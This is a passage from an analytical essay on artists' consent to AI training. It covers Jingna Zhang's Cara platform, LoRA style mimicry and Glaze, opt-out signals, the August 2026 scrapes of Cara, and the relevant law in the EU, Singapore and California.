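Many artists are also in no position to wait. The 2026 study *Using the Tool That Replaces You* covers 30 freelancers in Bangladesh, 11 of them in design and media. Ten of those 11 used generative AI, and six of the ten said it was replacing human work. Jiang and colleagues' respondents mostly lived in North America and Europe, and 85% of them never used generative AI in their work. Some had clients who hired them partly because they avoided AI. An artist with such clients can refuse the tools much more easily than a freelancer whose competitors use them to deliver a logo in 15 minutes.

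Zhang's demand for permission has wide support. Kyi and colleagues interviewed 20 creative workers: seven artists and designers, six writers, and seven people in software and engineering jobs. Almost all wanted companies to ask before training on their work. All wanted payment, although many employees thought their salary was enough while they held the job. They disagreed more about credit. Some didn't want their names attached to a model because they couldn't control what users made with it, and one designer worried about far-right groups.

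The interviews also show that consent has limits. The interviewees who thought it unnecessary were employees who said their company owned the work. Others doubted that they could refuse their employer, and Kyi and colleagues conclude that the freedom to refuse may be only theoretical when work is scarce. Zhang can license or withhold her own photographs, but a concept artist at a film studio usually can't, because the studio owns the pictures and could agree to training over the artist's objections. The 203,800 jobs in Zhang's most prominent statistic are all payroll jobs, so many of the people it describes might gain little from an opt-in rule for copyright owners.

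Artists are less united on payment than these interviews suggest. In *Foregrounding Artist Opinions*, Lovato, Zimmerman and colleagues (2024) surveyed 459 artists and found that 62% considered AI models a threat to art workers, while 45% considered them a positive development for art, with some agreeing with both. About half said they didn't need payment for training, though they cared who profited from their work. Artists agreed much more on disclosure, with 80% wanting developers to reveal in detail which pictures they had used. Zhang's wishlist includes a similar item, and disclosure would help artists who want to refuse as well as those who want to be paid.

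### Style mimicry and Glaze

Even a strict consent rule for AI companies would leave artists open to style mimicry, in which someone uses a model to make pictures that look like a particular artist's work. One method that takes relatively little computing power is low-rank adaptation (LoRA). To imitate Zhang, someone could download an openly available model, collect a small set of her photographs and caption each one with a made-up word that stands for her style. Their software would then train the model on these photographs in the usual way, but keep the model's original numbers fixed and adjust a much smaller set of new ones.

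Training with LoRA takes far less memory because it involves far fewer numbers. A 1,000 by 1,000 grid of numbers inside the model has a million entries, but LoRA can represent the change to that grid as the product of two thin grids, one 1,000 by 8 and the other 8 by 1,000, with 16,000 entries in total. The resulting file is small enough to share easily. Anyone who loads it alongside the original model and types the made-up word can generate new pictures in something like Zhang's style.

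The person doing this may be a hobbyist with no connection to the company that made the model. Even if the company had trained only on licensed pictures, users could adapt an openly released model to imitate an artist who had refused. The artist may lose commissions, and people may circulate offensive pictures that appear to be hers. She can ask the uploader to take the adapted model down. According to Michigan Public's *New tools help artists fight AI by directly disrupting the systems*, Yacine Jernite of Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models, said in 2023 that developers tend to agree to such requests but don't have to.

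Glaze, a free tool from the University of Chicago, is meant to spoil pictures for this kind of training. The artist runs a picture through it before posting. The software picks a very different style and makes small pixel changes that are hard for people to notice but move the picture toward that style in the model's internal representation. In an example from Scientific American's *Inside the Race to Protect Artists from Artificial Intelligence*, a bubbly cartoon might register with a model as Cubist. A LoRA trained on enough of these cartoons connects the artist's name with Cubist features and produces the wrong look. Glaze can't protect pictures copied before the artist treated them.

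Zhang tested Glaze on her own work and told NPR in 2023 that "it does interrupt the final output when an image is trained on my style." Glaze is meant to do this, but her remark doesn't include which model she used or how many pictures, so it is weak evidence about other artists or later models. In the same Michigan Public article, Gautam Kamath, who studies the robustness of AI models at the University of Waterloo, cautioned that nobody could guarantee such defenses would still work a week later.

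Cara began offering Glaze in 2023 so that artists could protect pictures as they posted them. Zhang writes that the platform paused the feature because demand overwhelmed its resources. Glaze computes the changes for each picture separately, which takes a lot of computing power. One illustrator told Scientific American that the process could take a couple of hours. Artists who run Glaze at home use their own computers, but Cara had to supply the computing power for everyone who used the feature, and Cara had more than 1.25 million users by the time of the white paper. Zhang took the demand as evidence that artists want protection built into the sites they already use, and she asked researchers for tools that need less computing power.

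Outside tests have shown that people can remove this kind of protection, at least in part. Zhang replies that artists are wrong to dismiss a defense because it is imperfect. She compares it to a visible watermark, which a thief can erase but still shows that the photographer tried to protect her copyright and may help her in court. The comparison doesn't fit Glaze very well, because anyone can see a watermark and Glaze is designed to go unnoticed. An artist who relied on Glaze in court might have to show that the copier knew it was there. In practice, Glaze makes mimicry more trouble, which may put off a casual imitator. A patient one can save the glazed pictures and wait for a better way to remove the protection, and the artist can't strengthen copies that someone else already has.

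## Cara, opt-outs and the scrapes of August 2026

In late 2022 AI-generated images were flooding ArtStation, a portfolio site for artists, and Zhang hoped it would ban them. Instead ArtStation announced that it did not want to stifle AI research, according to Creative Bloq's *The rise of Cara*. Zhang built Cara as an alternative, with a small team of volunteers and her own money, and opened it for public testing in January 2023. ArtStation has since moved some way toward her position. In *ArtStation is taking action against AI art*, Foley (2026) reported in September that the site was acting against AI-generated images, nearly four years after the protests.

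### Cara's rules and growth

Cara does not host AI-generated images, and it screens uploads with Hive's detection software. Its "About" page leaves open the possibility of hosting such work if regulation resolves the ethical and privacy problems with training data. The ban is hard to enforce perfectly. In her white paper, Zhang cites a 2024 study in which ordinary viewers correctly told human from AI images 59% of the time, expert artists 83% and a detector 88%. Experts who also used detection tools reached 93%. A site that relied on a detector that accurate would misjudge about one picture in eight, sometimes rejecting an artist's own work.

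Cara also adds a NoAI tag to its users' pictures by default and has a robots.txt file, which lists the pages that automated programs may fetch. A crawler, a program that collects web pages in bulk, is supposed to first check this file for its own name and skip whatever the file rules out. The NoAI tag is a similar request in the code of an individual page. A crawler can ignore both and download the picture anyway.

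Cara has so far avoided venture capital, but in 2024 Zhang told Creative Bloq that she was considering investors as well as subscriptions, provided she kept control. She was also considering registering Cara as a public benefit corporation, so that investors could not force it to put profit first.

She needed the money because Cara had grown much faster than she planned. After Meta announced that it would train AI on posts from Facebook and Instagram, Cara went from 40,000 to 650,000 users in one week in June 2024, according to My Modern Met's *Cara, the Anti-AI Social Media Platform for Artists*. It passed a million users within a few weeks and ran up a $96,000 server bill. Storing and serving pictures made up only about 15% of its costs. Most of the rest came from likes, comments and notifications, which constantly query the database.

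Zhang called the surge "a validation of the movement" and said it showed that a million people cared about the issue. The timing suggests that Meta's plan drove many to join, but registering is free, and some artists were tired of algorithms that hid their posts from their followers. By August 2026 Cara had 1.5 million registered users, according to Nanda, though that figure doesn't measure how many still posted there.

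Meta's plan also shows how much an opt-out depends on who offers it. Instagram users in the EU could object, but those in most other countries had to make their posts private, according to BluPrint (2024). A private account is of little use to illustrators who need art directors to find them.

### One tagged picture

Zhang's main practical objection to opt-outs is that the notice doesn't stay with a picture when someone copies it. If an illustrator posts a painting of a fox on Cara, a crawler that obeys Cara's robots.txt file will skip it. But a fan might save the picture and repost it on a site that allows AI crawlers. The NoAI tag was part of Cara's web page, so the saved file doesn't contain it. The same crawler can then record the painting's address on the second site, along with the fan's caption, and a developer can later download the picture from that address and train on it.

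In this example, neither the crawler nor the developer has ignored a notice, and the illustrator may never learn about the repost. If she does, she can ask the fan or the site to remove it, but the developer may already have a copy.

Zhang asks researchers for a signature and rights information that nobody can remove from an image file, and that AI companies would respect as their crawlers respect robots.txt. Publishers already have at least ten separate ways to object to training, according to *AI preferences and opt-out signals* by IPTC, a standards body for the news industry. IPTC recommended thirteen techniques in March 2026. Some of the existing methods put the notice in the image's metadata, the descriptive information stored in the file. But a screenshot doesn't keep the metadata, and some websites remove it when a user uploads a picture. With so many signals, an artist also can't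 be sure which ones a particular developer checks.

Zhang writes in the white paper that the EU's protection for opt-outs is "impossible to enforce," which is too strong. If a developer took the fox painting directly from Cara, the illustrator could argue in an EU court that the tag validly reserved her rights, and the developer's download records might prove where the copy came from. The EU AI Act also requires companies that offer general-purpose models to have a policy for identifying and respecting such reservations, and as adopted it lets the European Commission fine them from August 2026. Zhang's claim is more convincing for reposts. The illustrator would have to discover that her painting was in the training data, trace the copy, and persuade a court that her notice on Cara also covered the fan's upload.

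### The case for opt-outs

The argument for opt-outs starts from the idea that learning from public material should be free unless there is a good reason to restrict it. Perault (2026) argues in *Preserving the Freedom to Learn in AI* that anyone who can lawfully access information should be able to read it, analyze it and build on it. He thinks restricting public information would hurt start-ups and concentrate the AI market, though he also wants publishers to have some control. He was writing for Andreessen Horowitz, a venture capital firm that invests in AI companies and so has a financial interest in the question. His point about concentration is still a good one, because Meta could ask for its users' agreement in its terms of service, while a start-up with no users would have to find and pay artists one by one.

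Jernite of Hugging Face similarly told Michigan Public that data should be broadly available for research and development, but that companies should respect artists who opt out.

Opt-outs also do some good. Patringenaru of the University of California, San Diego, described a study in which large companies' crawlers generally obeyed robots.txt. Bytespider, owned by TikTok's parent company ByteDance, was the only crawler the researchers could clearly show disobeying it. So Cara's notices probably keep many of the biggest crawlers away from Cara itself, which Zhang's critics don't usually acknowledge.

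Most artists don't use opt-outs, often because they can't, and this is the harder problem for those who support them. Researchers looked at 1,100 artists' websites and found that more than three quarters were on hosting platforms, most of which don't let users edit robots.txt. Squarespace offers a switch for blocking AI crawlers, but only 17% of the artists there had turned it on. *Creators Need AI Opt-Out Tools They Can Actually Use* (Hingle, 2026) reports that in a survey of 203 professional artists, 75% wanted to block these crawlers, yet 59% had never heard of robots.txt. Artists who don't know the file exists haven't consented to anything by leaving it unedited. The researchers recruited through Discord and professional networks, so their sample may be more hostile to AI than artists in general.

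McKernan, one of the artists suing Stability AI, told Michigan Public that some companies offer no opt-out and that others make the process difficult. Hingle proposes making the tools easier to use. Cara has in effect done this by objecting on behalf of everyone who joins, and I expect a default like that to matter more than another technical standard would. But it doesn't help with reposts or with people who see the notice and copy the pictures anyway.

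### The August 2026 scrapes

The first person to do this on a large scale was a Reddit user whom Nanda calls by his nickname, Heft. In mid-August 2026 he announced on a forum for defenders of AI art that he had copied over 12 million works, about 12 terabytes, from Cara. He said it had cost him less than $10 and called it a "fun project," according to PetaPixel's *Tech Bro Scrapes Anti-AI Photo App Cara, Then Gloats About It*. Zhang made the scrape public on Instagram on 14 August and had to pay a few thousand dollars in extra server fees.

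Cara already had measures against bots besides its notices. It had also stayed out of federated services, which pass posts between separately run sites, though this made it less popular with some artists. PetaPixel pointed out that a base image model needs billions of captioned pictures, and suspected that Heft chose Cara because of its stance on AI. The collection could still have done harm, since a LoRA needs only a small set of pictures to imitate one artist. Cara's ban on AI images may even make it more attractive to scrapers, because it filters out many generated pictures.

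Nanda writes that the scrapers took images to share with AI developers and that Heft considered Cara's pictures open source and free to take, but Heft has said he never intended to give the data to anyone. Nanda's description fits the later scrapers better, since they published what they took. Heft apologized after seeing how hurt the artists were and said he had deleted his copy. The public evidence for the deletion comes from Heft himself, including a screenshot that Zhang shared.

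A second person then collected links to pictures on Cara and metadata about them, and posted both on Hugging Face. This scraper had no previous experience and used generative AI tools, which is why Zhang worries that scraping is getting easier. Nanda reported on 25 August that the scraper had released images and that the data was still up despite many takedown requests. Three days later, Wired reported more precisely that the upload consisted of 8.5 million links and the metadata, without the picture files, and that Hugging Face had removed the metadata but left the links. The two reports are mostly compatible if Hugging Face removed the metadata between them, or if it removed only part of what Cara's users had complained about.

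Leaving the links up still matters because developers can use them to download the pictures, as they can with LAION's lists. Cara could break the links by changing its pictures' addresses, but people would still have any pictures they had already downloaded.

On 22 August Zhang revealed a third scrape. Someone had taken 123,000 images and users' bios, some with personal information, and put them on a torrent site. This scrape had about 1% as many pictures as Heft's, but it is probably the hardest to undo, because people download torrent files from one another's computers and no single company can delete every copy.

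Zhang started a legal fund the next day. It raised $66,000 in a day, according to PCWPlus' *A Cara felvenné a harcot az adatlopással szemben*, and had reached $70,000 by the time of Nanda's article. She said that she would spend the money first on advice about what Cara could do. PCWPlus went further than she did and expected Cara to join the wave of artists' lawsuits soon. The artists, not Cara, generally own the copyright in their pictures, so Cara might need a claim based on the use of its servers or its terms of service, or individual artists might have to sue.

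She also refused to close Cara to people without accounts, because she thinks artists should be able to show their work publicly without losing their rights. In the white paper, she warned that disabling right-clicks or splitting pictures into pieces barely slows a scraper, while an art director who can't save a picture for a presentation may give up on hiring the artist. A login page would probably have similar drawbacks, and a scraper could register for an account.

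### Lantern

After apologizing, Heft built a tool that let Cara's users check whether the second scraper had taken their pictures. Wired described him as a student in North America and reported that he also began helping Cara troubleshoot. In late August 2026, he and Zhang were still building Lantern, a larger matching tool meant to tell artists whether their work is in a public AI dataset and where to find it.

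Lantern is based on what Wired called a "one-way fingerprint," a short code that software makes from a picture and that nobody can use to rebuild it. Lantern would compare the code for an artist's picture with the codes for pictures in a dataset, and a match would suggest that the dataset contains a copy. The artist could search for her picture without adding it to another public collection.

How well this works will depend on the type of fingerprint. A fingerprint that checks whether two files are identical changes completely if someone resizes or crops the picture, so it would miss many reposts. One based on how the picture looks can still match after small changes, but it sometimes matches two different pictures that look similar. For a dataset made up of links, someone would also have to download the pictures before Lantern could fingerprint them.

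Lantern couldn't search a company's private training data, and a match wouldn't prove that anyone had trained a model on the picture. Lantern would be most useful for takedown requests and for lawsuits against people who publish scraped collections, and less useful for Zhang's suit against Google.

### The charge of false security

After the first scrape, critics accused Cara of giving artists a false sense of security, according to AsiaOne's *Singapore photographer devastated after 12 million images on anti-AI art platform scraped* (2026). But some supporters of AI disapproved of what Heft had done.

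Zhang had written in the white paper, well over a year earlier, that no known technology could stop someone determined to scrape a website. Cara also states in its FAQ that the tags will not deter unethical scrapers. It would therefore be unfair to say that she promised artists their pictures were safe.

Some people got that impression anyway. QM Centre for Creative Collaboration's *Ownership* describes Cara as a platform that "automatically blocks AI scrapers" on a page about how creative workers protect themselves. Zhang's description of Cara as a "safe space" probably contributed to the impression. An artist who had read only the slogans could reasonably have uploaded more work, or larger files, than she would have after reading the warnings. Cara could reduce this problem by putting the warnings on the upload page.

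The critics are right that notices alone are weak. Plagiarism Today's *Why I’m Giving Up on Blocking AI Bots (For Now)* (2026) concludes that asking bots to leave doesn't work and is probably unenforceable. But blocking them takes expertise or an outside service such as Cloudflare, and can shut out real visitors who use corporate networks or privacy tools. Cara relies on volunteers and needs to be easy for clients to visit, so it can't block very aggressively without harming the artists it is meant to help.

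### What Zhang asks of lawmakers

Zhang wants governments to protect artists from unauthorized training, but she has said little about how. The white paper contains only a brief call for governments to regulate quickly. After Heft's scrape, she complained that neither laws nor governments were helping artists, and appealed to lawmakers. She hopes the legal fund will help hold scrapers accountable.

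Her general position suggests an opt-in rule, but she has not said whether it should exempt research, what the penalties should be or who would enforce it. It is also unclear whether the rule would cover people who collect pictures or only those who train models. This matters for Cara because a law that applied only to AI developers might not cover a student who copied 12 million pictures but never trained a model.

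Of the places most relevant to Zhang's campaign, the EU comes closest to giving Cara's notices legal force, because its exception for commercial data mining does not cover works whose rightsholders have opted out. Courts still have to decide which machine-readable signals count as opting out, and research organizations can mine works for scientific purposes even if the rightsholder objects. The rule also leaves it to artists to opt out, which is less than Zhang wants.

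Singapore, where Zhang is from, is much more favorable to developers. Its Copyright Act 2021 allows anyone with lawful access to a work to copy it for computational data analysis, including for commercial purposes, and a website's terms cannot override this permission. The law restricts sharing the copies, so it would probably not excuse putting pictures on a torrent site. In July 2026 the country's data protection commission issued guidance that lets organizations developing generative AI scrape publicly available personal data without consent, Nanda reports. If the data is behind a barrier such as a paywall or a registration page, they must carefully assess whether it still counts as public. The guidance covers personal data, so it applies more to Cara users' bios than to their art. By keeping Cara open to everyone, Zhang gives up the argument that this data is not public, which a registration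 page might have supported.

Both of Zhang's class actions are pending in California, where scraping public material for training is not clearly illegal. Federal copyright law governs the main question about copying. The state's training-data law, AB 2013, which took effect in January 2026, requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their datasets, including whether these contain copyrighted material. Developers don't have to list individual works or ask anyone's permission, so Zhang could learn from a summary that a company had used copyrighted photographs, but not whether any were hers.
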